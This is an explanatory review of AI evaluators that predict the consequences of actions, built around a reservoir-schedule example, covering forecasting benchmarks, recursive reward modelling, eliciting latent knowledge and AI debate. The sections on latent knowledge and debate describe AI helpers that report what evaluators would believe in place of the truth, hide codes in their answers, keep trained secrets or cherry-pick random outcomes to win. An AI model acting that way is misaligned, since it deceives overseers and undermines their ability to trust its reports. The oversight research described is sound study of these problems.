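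The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a similar contest between ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability the bots gave it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a lead of only 0.26 points, well within what chance would produce. According to Metaculus, typical questions in the spring contest asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or what petrol would cost in April, and every question had an answer within about five months. An AI evaluator is now about as good as an expert on questions like these. A collapse in fish numbers would take longer to show up, and people would measure it much less carefully than the price of petrol.

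Such contests also include few rare events, since these seldom happen in time to be scored. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using simulated worlds. The researchers paused a simulation, gave each model a written report on the state of the simulated world, and asked what would happen next. They then ran the simulation forward 1,000 times from the same point and compared each forecast with the share of runs in which the event occurred.

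In one set of tests using cities in an open-source version of the computer game SimCity, all 24 models overestimated the chance of rare events. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated by less. Lee and colleagues asked for the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, and more reasoning might have improved the forecasts. An evaluator with this bias would identify the reservoir's flood risk but might predict so many other disasters that the company started ignoring its forecasts.

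When predicting quantities, the models instead set their upper estimates too low. Lee and colleagues asked them for a value that the outcome should exceed only a quarter of the time. In a strategy game, the outcome 150 turns ahead exceeded that value 56% of the time. In historical records of measles in the United States, cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded it 82% of the time. The error appeared at every horizon tested in both settings. A model can therefore exaggerate the chance of a disaster while underestimating how far a growing problem will spread. Forecasts in the strategy game also got worse the further ahead they looked, as they do when a guardrail tries to predict an agent's later steps.

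### What will happen and what the action will change

Suppose there are 10,000 fish in the river, and a forecaster correctly predicts that there will be 7,000 a year after the new schedule starts. If a hot summer would have reduced the number to 7,500 anyway, the schedule is responsible for only 500 of the 3,000 lost fish. The company can't work this out from the forecast alone, because it also needs to know how many fish there would have been without the new schedule.

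To evaluate an action, one has to compare two futures:

$$\text{Effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\text{new schedule})] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\text{old schedule})]$$

$Y$ is the outcome, such as the number of fish, and $\mathbb{E}$ is its expected value. The term $do$ means that somebody deliberately chooses the schedule, whatever the circumstances. In the chain above, the 6% risk under the new schedule still has to be compared with the risk under the old one. If the old schedule carried a 0.1 probability of very low spring flow and the later steps were the same, its risk was 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, so the new schedule adds four percentage points.

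Past records can mislead a forecaster about such effects. If the company has usually released little water during droughts, low releases and dead fish will appear together in its data, even in years when the heat killed most of the fish. Alexander (2026) gives a political example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A bad economy can bring the opposition to power and then continue after the election, so the opposition's victory predicts a bad economy without causing one.

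A forecasting contest cannot easily test this skill, because only one of the two futures happens. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters. Conditional questions are also only a step towards causal ones, as the election example shows.

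Researchers can return a simulation to a saved point, change one thing, and run it both with and without the change. Lee and colleagues did this with a model of an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people. They told language models that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a highly effective vaccine on day 21, and asked how many people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60. All 23 models compared did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. The models performed worst when only 25% of the population was vaccinated, perhaps because vaccinating nearly everyone stops the epidemic, while the effect of a partial programme is harder to work out.

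For the same epidemics without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of equations that used only the information in the report. This suggests a language model should use a specialised tool for some forecasts. For the reservoir, an evaluator could use a hydraulic model to calculate water levels and a language model to consider who depends on them.

In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues revealed one true fact about the future and let the models revise an earlier forecast. Where the fact made a substantial difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the originals. In an earlier pilot of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), by Lee, Merrill and Karger, telling Claude Opus 4.5 about a real change to the game made its forecasts much less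 accurate, while adding a condition that changed nothing had almost no effect. The pilot was small and used an older model, but it suggests that the conditional wording of the questions did not cause the drop in accuracy.

Models that work directly with measurements have similar trouble. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested general-purpose models that continue a series of readings, using two physical systems whose controls had been set at random. The models underestimated the effects of changing the controls by a factor of two to five. If closing a gate lowered the river by 50 centimetres, a model with an error of that size would predict a drop of only 10 to 25.

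Bai also found that for two of the models, a simple test could recover much of the true effect from their internal workings, even though their forecasts did not reflect it. Further training on interventions closed 52% to 61% of the gap and made ordinary forecasts only 1% to 3% worse. The weakness therefore seems to come largely from the models' training, and developers may be able to fix much of it. In the meantime, a model's low error on last year's river data is a poor reason to trust its prediction about a schedule the company has never tried.

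### Predicting the results of experiments

A randomised trial provides the missing comparison by giving a treatment to some people and not to others. If a model predicts the result before anyone publishes it, researchers can check its forecast against a measured real-world effect. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and it matched or beat human forecasters.

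A correlation can be high even when every predicted effect is twice as large as the real one. Answering a survey is also very different from changing what one does. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the same approach gave low correlations for field experiments, which observe behaviour in everyday settings, and for differences between demographic groups. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui, Li and Zhou used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments, they recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Wider impacts are often interactions of this kind. For example, the same water release can be harmless to one farm and ruinous to another with a shallower pump.

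*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports better results on field experiments, with 78% accuracy across 276 of them. The system did worse on complex social issues such as ethnicity and social norms. The experiments came from well-known economics literature, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, took more care to rule out the possibility that models had already seen the results. Economists often register a plan before they run a trial. Vivalt gave models these plans and asked them to predict the results. The test included only papers that came out after each model's training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, and half of them were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect.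 The standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies across the people studied. If farm incomes had a standard deviation of $20,000, an error of 0.053 standard deviations would be about $1,060.

The model's median error was low partly because most of the effects were small. It still clearly beat guessing the average effect from the other papers, which gave a median error of 0.082. Its average error was 0.098, nearly twice its median, so a minority of forecasts missed by much more.

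The models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. This may be as useful to an evaluator as the accuracy of the forecasts, because the company can pay for a proper study where the range is wide.

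This is the best evidence so far that AI can predict the effects of real actions on people. But the economists had already chosen the treatment, the population and the outcomes and described them in detail, so the models didn't have to work out that a group like the farmers mattered. Vivalt found that models tended to do better when the plans were longer, and warned that well-documented trials may be the easiest to forecast. Nearly all the studies were also randomised trials, which a company can't run when its action affects a single river.

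### Environmental reviews

Experts have predicted the environmental effects of dams, mines and roads for decades in environmental impact statements, the reports that many countries require before a large project can go ahead. To be an improvement, an AI evaluator only has to predict such effects better than these experts do.

In *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (1991), Ralf Buckley compared numerical predictions from environmental impact statements with monitoring data from the finished projects and put their average accuracy at 44%. Predictions were less accurate where the damage turned out worse than expected. An audit like this can only cover effects that somebody measured and predictions that were specific enough to test, which excludes a prediction such as "minor impacts on fish".

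Researchers could test a language model in the same way by giving it the information available before an old project began, asking for numerical predictions, and comparing those with the later measurements. They would have to choose obscure projects, because the outcomes of well-known ones might be in the model's training data.

NEPAQuAD (Phan et al., 2024) tests how well models answer questions about environmental impact statements. These very long documents are written under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US federal agencies to assess the effects of their major decisions. The test compares models' answers with reference answers based on the text. Models generally did better when they received selected passages than when they received the whole document. A high score shows that a model can find what a statement predicts about fish, but not that the prediction is right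 or that the model could have made a better one. A model that reads accurately could still help the people below the dam, who may have a few weeks to respond to a thousand-page report.

### Does imagining the outcome help?

When a model improves its answer after forecasting the consequences, the forecast may not be the cause. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this in a text game where an agent does household chores. Before each move, the agent wrote down what it expected to happen after each possible action and then scored the options. Chen and Chen replaced these notes with other text and kept everything else the same.

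Across 1,590 separate decisions, giving the agent notes on the true outcome of each action raised the accuracy of three models by 8 to 11 percentage points. Notes containing the agent's own predictions changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, and not reliably in either direction. The models did read the notes, because they chose much worse when the notes described the wrong actions. Their own predictions added little to the information they were already using. The smallest model predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions.

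The result was different over whole games. Qwen-27B completed 81.3% of games without any notes and 90.3% with its own predictions, about as many as with the true outcomes (88.8%). But when it followed a prediction that the object it needed would be in a new place, the object was there only 32% of the time. Notes that only reminded the agent of what it had already seen gave two thirds of the improvement. Chen and Chen concluded that simulation helps mostly by reminding an agent of what it already knows when it has to choose. The evidence for this is weaker for the other model they tested over whole games, which improved by 6 points with its own predictions but by only 1.5 with the reminders.

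This could also explain the results that Sun and colleagues reported, particularly when GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and did the forecasting. They compared their method with alternatives such as step-by-step reasoning, but not with a version that used irrelevant or shuffled events, so their projected events may have worked mainly as a reminder. This remains a guess, because a household game is very different from advice about public policy, but reminders would be useful in either case. A scheduler focused on electricity prices might never mention that fish eggs die when they dry out, even if it could state that fact when asked.

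A reminder cannot supply information the model never had. In the household game, true outcomes helped most when the agent needed to look somewhere new, raising accuracy by about 20 points. The agent's own predictions made little difference there. Predictions from another model helped only if that model had more knowledge. Qwen-27B's predictions raised the smallest model's accuracy by 5 points, but the smallest model's predictions made both larger models worse. So an evaluator weaker than the scheduler could make the schedule worse, unless it has information the scheduler lacks. The company could provide some by making a trial release on a few spring nights and having a biologist compare the gravel beds with those on nights that followed the old schedule.

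## Recursive reward modelling: AI helpers for the human evaluator

To decide whether the power company should adopt the schedule, someone still has to judge whether to believe the forecast and how much each effect matters. A manager there may not be able to tell a sound prediction about spawning from one that merely reads well. Recursive reward modelling gives human evaluators AI helpers, then uses their assisted judgments to train more capable AI.

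### The procedure

Leike and colleagues described a loop that starts with a simple task. For the reservoir, it might go like this:

1. People train a first helper, A1, by ordinary reward modelling. They choose a task whose results they can judge unaided, such as summarising a year of readings from river gauges.
2. They use A1 to help them judge a second system, A2, which predicts from such readings when the spawning beds will dry out. Their verdicts train a reward model, and the reward model trains A2.
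3. They repeat the process, so that at step k, A(k−1) helps people judge the work of A(k). A3 could be the scheduler itself.

A helper might gather background information, summarise large amounts of data, interpret the inner workings of the system being evaluated, or solve a smaller problem the user gives it. In one of the original examples, people want to train an AI to write fantasy novels, but reading every draft would take too long. Helpers therefore summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, tasks that most educated people could do even though few could write the novel.

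The scheme works only if each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task of the system it helps to evaluate. This is true of the novel but less clear for the reservoir, where predicting the effect on the fish may be harder than writing the schedule.

With more levels, people do a smaller share of the evaluation themselves. Leike and colleagues compared this to a company in which managers evaluate only their own staff, all the way up to the chief executive. Such a company can do things that no employee could do or even assess alone, but bad news can fail to reach the top.

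### Judging a plan by its largest weakness

In ordinary reward modelling, the acting system looks for a plan $x$ that the judge will accept. Leike and colleagues wrote this as $\exists x.\, \varphi(x)$, meaning that there is some plan $x$ for which the verdict $\varphi$ is favourable. Adding a helper changes the formula to

$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; \varphi(x, y)$$

This means that there is a plan $x$ that the judge would accept whatever objection $y$ the helper raised. The acting system proposes a plan, and the helper names the largest weakness it can find. The judge decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, and passes or fails the plan on that basis. The acting system wins if the plan passes, and the helper wins if it fails. (This resembles debate.)

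Suppose the scheduler proposes a plan that earns an extra $2 million. The helper points out that the plan would dry up the spawning gravel, and the judge rejects it. A second plan earns $1.6 million and keeps the gravel wet but leaves the farmers' pumps dry in July, so the judge rejects that too. A third earns $1.3 million, and the worst objection the helper can find is some extra wear on a turbine, so the judge accepts it. The helper came up with all three objections, and the judge only had to weigh them.

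The judge's acceptance of the plan is meaningful only if the helper looked for the most serious objection and was able to find it. If the helper missed one, the judge has shown only that the plan survives some objections.

More levels allow a reply to the objection, a reply to that reply, and so on, and each level adds another "for all" or "there is" to the formula. Leike and colleagues noted that mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about with a finite number of these alternations, and took this to suggest that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the analogy assumes that the judge can settle the final question, as a quick calculation does in the complexity-theory version. An argument about the reservoir may end with a claim such as "fewer than half the eggs will survive", which nobody can check until spring.

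### When the evaluation leaves something out

Judging a whole schedule is a large task, so the company might divide it among four helpers. One covers fish and learns from biologists' verdicts. The others cover farms, flood safety and the law, and learn from farmers, engineers and lawyers. A manager then combines their reports into one verdict.

Leike and colleagues warned that this division has to be exhaustive, because the new system may push any neglected part of the outcome in an arbitrary direction. Suppose no helper is assigned riverbank erosion, and the scheduler is choosing between lowering the river over four hours each night and lowering it in thirty minutes. The fast version earns $10,000 more a year, but wet banks are more likely to collapse when the water beside them drops quickly. If all four helpers rate the two versions equally, the extra $10,000 gives the fast version the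 higher total, so training favours it even if the scheduler has no tendency to damage riverbanks.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) presents a formal model of this situation, in which an AI's reward covers only some of the features of the world that people care about. Resources are limited, so improving one feature may require making another worse. At the reservoir, each restriction to protect fish, farms or flood safety reduces revenue, and changing the flow more abruptly is one of the few remaining ways to earn it back. The banks could therefore end up worse with four helpers than with none.

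To prevent such omissions, Leike and colleagues proposed having one agent draw up the division and another suggest what is missing. This would probably work for erosion, a familiar problem below dams, because the manager could easily see why it belonged on the list once the second agent named it.

The proposal helps much less with effects that are unfamiliar or specific to one river. Language models are worse at finding what a list omits than at judging what is already on it. People also train the agent by rewarding suggestions they recognise as important, so it is not rewarded for suggesting an effect whose importance they fail to see. Adding a third agent to look for the second one's omissions would not remove this limit.

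Leike and colleagues also suggested basing the feedback on what later happens in the real world. That could expose an effect that no person or AI had listed, as long as somebody noticed it. Feedback about a slowly retreating bank might come ten years too late to help this river, although records from older dams could provide it sooner. A farmer who has watched the bank for thirty years might be a better source than either agent.

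### How errors pass between levels

Even with a complete list, a mistake at one level can spoil the training of the next. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors would grow or die out. If there are five levels and each independently keeps the verdict right 95% of the time, the chance that the verdict survives all of them is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

With ten levels it would be 0.60, assuming the levels fail independently. If every level failed on the same difficult questions, as many as 95% of verdicts could still be right. The other 5% would all be on those difficult questions, probably including ones about delayed effects on a river.

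Correction between levels could improve these figures. If a checker at each level catches and repairs half of the errors, each level is right 97.5% of the time, and 88% of verdicts are still correct after all five. But if the checker also wrongly overturns 2% of correct verdicts, the figure falls to 80%, little better than with no checker. If it wrongly overturned more than about 2.6%, the results would be worse than with no checker.

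Leike and colleagues suggested ensembles, or groups of agents, as another form of correction. A majority vote among three helpers at each level would raise the survival rate to 96% if their errors were independent, but it would not help if the helpers were copies of one model that all made the same mistake.

How the levels communicate also matters. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes systems that discard their working when they finish a subtask and pass on only the result. An error in the working then affects other parts of the task only if it makes the result wrong.

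*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-running AI agents, discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors, but that these errors lie deeper in the structure of their reasoning, where a model is especially bad at finding its own mistakes. If so, self-correction could become less effective as models improve, and the company would do better to check the fish helper against a gauge on the gravel bed than to ask the helper to recheck its own work.

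*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the finished process as a tree in which people consult models that learned from people who consulted other models. The paper calls the alignment of this tree "a very open question", even assuming that reward modelling works perfectly at every level.

### Experiments with AI help

The basic step, in which a model helps a person judge another model's work, is easier to test than a whole tree. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find as many faults as they could in summaries of stories and articles. People who saw eight criticisms written by a model found about 50% more faults than those who worked alone.

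Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a person had deliberately hidden. People found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. About the same share of their criticisms were valid (71% with help and 73% without), so they were not accepting everything the model wrote.

Most of the model's criticisms were about things the summary had left out, which is encouraging for using an agent to find omissions. But the model could compare each summary with the original text, while an agent checking a list of side effects would have no complete account of the river's future to compare it with.

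Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew, and concluded that even large models might have relevant knowledge they left out of their criticisms. Today's models are far stronger, but a helper that detects a problem without mentioning it still wouldn't help the evaluator.

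Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested several levels of criticism by giving 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Some people answered directly, some compared two earlier answers and gave their own, and some compared two of those comparisons. On the mathematics questions, accuracy was 66% for direct answers, 83% with one level of criticism, 91% with two and 94% with three.

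Each level draws on more people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared the results with simple votes that took about the same effort. In mathematics, a majority vote among five direct answers scored 82%, compared with 91% for the second level of criticism. The gains over voting among direct answers were smaller in most other subjects. On Chinese reading, voting among first-level criticisms did just as well as the second level.

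The pattern was less steady when an AI wrote the answers and the earlier criticisms. With the larger of two Qwen models on harder mathematics, people scored 44% alone, 69% when comparing the AI's answers, 70% at the second level and 66% at the third. The third level was worse than the second in three of the four combinations of model and subject. Each difference is only a few questions, so the results don't prove that a third level hurts, but they don't support the idea that evaluation keeps getting easier with each level.

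The test also excluded questions that the AI always got wrong, which are the ones where a judge most needs help. In a separate test with AI critics, a smaller Qwen model gave the right answer 98% of the time when both answers it was comparing were right, and 1% of the time when both were wrong. Newer models may do much better, but the result shows how several levels of criticism can depend on the answers supplied at the first level.

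### When help makes people worse

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied a harder situation for the human judge, in which the AI was already better at the task overall. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, rated every sentence and gave its confidence in each rating. When its confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used people's ratings instead. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%.

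| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same, with AI-selected evidence for the people | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, Jain and colleagues found that people's scores depended heavily on which parts of the AI's output they saw. When the AI was right, people scored 71% alone, 79% when they saw the evidence (its search results and selected quotations), and 86% when they also saw its reasoning and verdict. When the AI was wrong, people scored 62% alone and 64% when they saw only the evidence, but those who also saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than people working alone. Showing people two opposing arguments didn't help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong.

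As the raters gained practice, their average accuracy without help rose from 75% to 83%, and the evidence stopped making a measurable difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the 91.3%, since some of the people who received evidence had taken part in earlier rounds. With the practised raters and no help, the combined system reached 90.3%.

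More recent studies found the same problem to varying degrees. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers helped people when its first choice was right. When its first choice was wrong, they got no meaningful benefit and adopted that wrong answer more than half the time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had a better result with court cases that one side had not contested. Reviewers sometimes followed bad advice, but they gained more from good advice than they lost, and reviewers working with the AI generally did better than either alone.

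The way people are prompted to think may also affect how many errors they miss. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained errors. The group given "Assumptions" prompts missed the fewest errors and the group given "WhatIf" prompts missed the most, though the difference was modest. An evaluator of side effects produces many what-if scenarios, so this experiment would be worth repeating with forecasts.

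People in these experiments didn't have to judge the consequences of an action. Their tasks involved summaries, exam questions, factual claims, court papers and plans for a piece of writing, and nearly all could be judged on evidence that already existed. The results support showing the person judging the reservoir the fish helper's sources before its conclusion. They don't show that this person would then recognise a bad forecast, and a five-year forecast provides little of the quick feedback that could help people learn when to trust the helper.

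### Reporting what people would believe

Suppose the fish helper has an accurate internal model of the river. It predicts that the new schedule will dry out the gravel near the banks, but that the company's only gauge, which sits in a deep pool, will show a normal level. A biologist asks whether the spawning beds will stay wet. The helper could give its own prediction, or it could give the answer the biologist would reach by looking at the gauge.

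*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls an AI a direct translator if it answers questions with what it knows, and a human simulator if it answers with what a human evaluator would believe. In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. It might predict a normal picture because it also predicts that a thief will tamper with the camera. The tampering is then part of the AI's "latent knowledge", which is information it uses in its predictions but people can't see in the output.

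Training the helper on questions whose answers people are sure of does not ensure that it stays honest on harder ones. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to the training questions, so they earn the same reward. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator earns more reward because it copies them.

Christiano and colleagues considered whether AI helpers could solve this, and named recursive reward modelling as one way to produce them. Helpers could teach people more about the river, so that people could label harder questions correctly. But even if the helpers worked as intended, training might give the acting system some facts more efficiently than any process that makes those facts understandable to people. A human simulator could then copy the beliefs of well-assisted people and still leave out the gravel. This worst-case argument doesn't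 show how often the problem would occur.

The Alignment Research Center, which published their work, then offered prizes for solutions. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. It grouped about 90% of them into families and organised these by their counterexamples. Three of the main ideas were:

- Reward the helper if its answers are useful to another AI. The helper might then hide a code in its answers instead of making them true.
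- Penalise sudden changes in the answers when the helper's internal state has barely changed. But a tiny internal change, like inserting the word "not" in a sentence, can represent a large change in the world.
- Penalise the helper for using too much of the predictor's internal information. Sometimes it takes less information to work out what people will believe than what is true.

A prize meant that a proposal had overcome the counterexamples published so far, not that it had solved the problem.

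Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, later proved a general limit on training AIs to answer honestly. They defined an honest answer as the most probable answer according to the AI's own model of the world. Suppose feedback is always correct during training, but the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation. If the training method doesn't favour any of the AIs that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will imitate the evaluator.

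So feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest helper, however good the feedback is, but it may still produce one. Friedl and colleagues did not rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings or otherwise favour honest systems. They also assumed that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which removes one of the difficulties that most worried Christiano and colleagues.

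Looking inside the model seems promising to the extent that accurate information stays readable when the model gives a false answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) identified whether it does as the crucial question. If the information is readable only when the model answers truthfully, the method will fail when people need it.

Researchers have made some practical progress. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that several techniques, some using the models' internal workings, helped auditors uncover secrets that researchers had trained models to keep. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that their developers censored. One of them, Qwen3-32B, scored 43% for honesty before any attempt at elicitation, compared with 94% for an uncensored model. In both cases the researchers could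 tell when a technique had worked because they already knew the right answers, which nobody has for the river.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good its evaluator is. Training with evaluators that range from weak to strong might teach the model that better evaluators reward the truth more reliably. In use, the model has to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This requires it to extend the pattern beyond every evaluator it was trained with, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will do so correctly.

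A cheaper option for the gravel beds is to put temporary gauges on them on randomly chosen nights and reward the helper for matching the readings. A helper that only repeated what a biologist would infer from the deep pool would then lose reward whenever the gravel dried out. The company could not do the same for the number of fish five years from now, so it would have to rely on the helper's honesty about the gravel carrying over to questions it can't yet check by measurement.

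## Debate: two AIs argue over the consequences

Debate is an attempt to make it safer to rely on an AI's word about things nobody can measure yet, by giving a second AI a reason to expose a false answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the rules:

1. Two AIs see the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
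4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information.
5. One AI's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate whether the company should adopt the new water release schedule. Alice answers yes. Bob answers no, because the gravel where the fish spawn will dry out at night. Alice replies that the fish in this stretch spawn only in the deep channel. Bob cites page 212 of a survey that found nests in the shallows. The manager can check that page even if they know nothing about fish.

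The proposal rests on the claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. If the claim holds, both AIs do best by telling the truth, even if neither cares about honesty. If Alice's answer is right, Bob can give the same one instead of arguing against it. Irving and colleagues thought only experiments could show where the claim is true.

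Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. The graph of consequences described earlier had 625 events at its fourth level, too many for a manager to read. Alice and Bob would follow one path through it, each making its strongest point at every turn. For this to work, the judge has to rule against Alice if one of its points is refuted, even if the rest were convincing. Irving and colleagues worried that people would find this unnatural.

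Debate is especially attractive for judging delayed effects. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of asking an AI how to secure a healthy climate 100 years from now. Following its advice for 100 years and then rewarding it if the climate was healthy would be too slow for training, and bad advice would do great damage in the meantime. In a debate, two AIs can each propose a plan and attack the other's, and the user can reward the more convincing AI straight away.

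Everitt and colleagues added that the winning plan is not guaranteed to be right. Like the shopping chatbot that told customers what they wanted to hear, a debating AI earns its reward before anyone knows the outcome. But debate adds an opponent that gains by pointing out false optimism. How much this helps depends on whether the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one.

### Shrinking a long dispute to one day

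Some disputes are too long for any judge to follow from beginning to end. Suppose Alice and Bob use a computer model that calculates tomorrow's state of the reservoir from today's, with no randomness. They agree on today's state but disagree about the state in 1,024 days. Irving and colleagues described a way to settle this:

1. Alice states what the model gives for day 512, halfway through.
2. If Bob accepts that figure, the error must be in the second half, because the two now agree on where that half starts and disagree on where it ends. If Bob rejects it, the error must be in the first half.
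3. They repeat this with the half that contains the error, so the disputed period shrinks from 1,024 days to 512, then 256, and so on.

After ten rounds, one day is left, since $1024 / 2^{10} = 1$. Alice and Bob might agree that the reservoir holds 500 million cubic metres on the morning of day 700, that 12 million will flow in and that the schedule releases 9 million. Alice says the reservoir will hold 498 million the next morning, and Bob says 503 million. The judge can do the sum without knowing anything about the other 1,023 days. A dispute over a billion days would take 30 rounds.

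If Alice's final figure is false, at least one step must be false, and an honest Bob who has run the model can always choose a half that contains a false step. Irving and colleagues connected this to complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that has to finish in a reasonable time. If one AI proposes answers, this judge can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as the round trip on the road map. If two AIs debate perfectly, it can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. They called this only an analogy because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

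A simpler limitation in the reservoir debate is that the judge learns whether Alice reported the model's output correctly, not whether the model is right about the river. If the model leaves out how fast wet gravel drains, Alice can report its output honestly and still win with a false forecast about the fish.

### When the outcome depends on chance

A realistic model of the reservoir has to include rain. Suppose each day is equally likely to be wet or dry, and Alice wants to persuade the judge that the reservoir will have plenty of room for a flood. Alice presents a simulation with ten dry days in a row. Bob objects, and the halving leads them to the sixth day. A dry day has a probability of one half, so the judge sees nothing wrong with it. The judge would say the same about any of the other nine, yet the probability of all ten is

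$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

Alice chose the weather to suit its case, but no single day shows this. The low probability of the whole sequence doesn't show it by itself either, because every exact sequence of ten wet and dry days has the same probability.

Irving and colleagues conceded that their protocol fails here and left the problem open. They considered letting Bob point to some total, such as the month's rainfall, that random variation would rarely produce, but doubted that such a total always exists. Bob could also present a second plausible simulation with a different ending, but a dishonest Bob could do the same against a fair simulation.

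Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found a way to stop either side from choosing the weather. For each day:

1. Alice states the probability that the day is dry, say 0.5.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop anything before the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
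3. If the result is no higher than Alice's stated probability, the day is dry. Otherwise it is wet.
4. If Bob thinks that Alice stated the wrong probability, Bob stops the debate. The judge then samples that one event many times and compares the results with Alice's figure.

If either number is truly random, so is the result, and Alice will get ten dry days in about one debate in 1,024. Alice can still lie about the probability, but that lie concerns a single step, which the judge can check.

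Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that under this protocol, Alice wins at least three fifths of the time if its claim is true and it argues honestly. If the claim is false, Alice wins at most two fifths of the time against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate enough times and taking the majority result makes the verdict as reliable as needed. The honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This was the main improvement on the 2018 proposal, in which an honest debater might have had to do an impossibly long calculation to win.

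The theorem assumes that small errors at each step don't add up to a large one. There has to be a number $K$ such that

$$\text{error in the final probability} < K \times \text{largest error at any one step}$$

The number of samples the judge needs grows with $K^2$, so the method saves effort only if $K$ is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. The reservoir's flood risk doesn't meet this condition if the debate goes day by day. A judge could hardly tell a daily flood probability of 0.001 from one of zero, but over 1,000 days it gives

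$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

An error of 0.001 per day has grown to 0.63, so $K$ is above 600, while the square root of 1,000 is about 32.

The judge also needs something to sample from. Weather records might work for rain, but nobody has recorded how these fish respond to a schedule the company has never tried. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the example of an AI that reviews studies of caffeine and learning. If the AI gives a three-quarters chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a study, the judge asks a sample of people and checks whether about three quarters of them do. A debate about the river could similarly show that three quarters of biologists expect spawning to fail, which is useful to know but is different from a three-quarters chance that it will fail.

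### Flaws that neither side can find

Doubly-efficient debate also requires Alice to write out its whole argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own working is short. The alternative is to break the question into parts and debate only one of them, as in the halving protocol.

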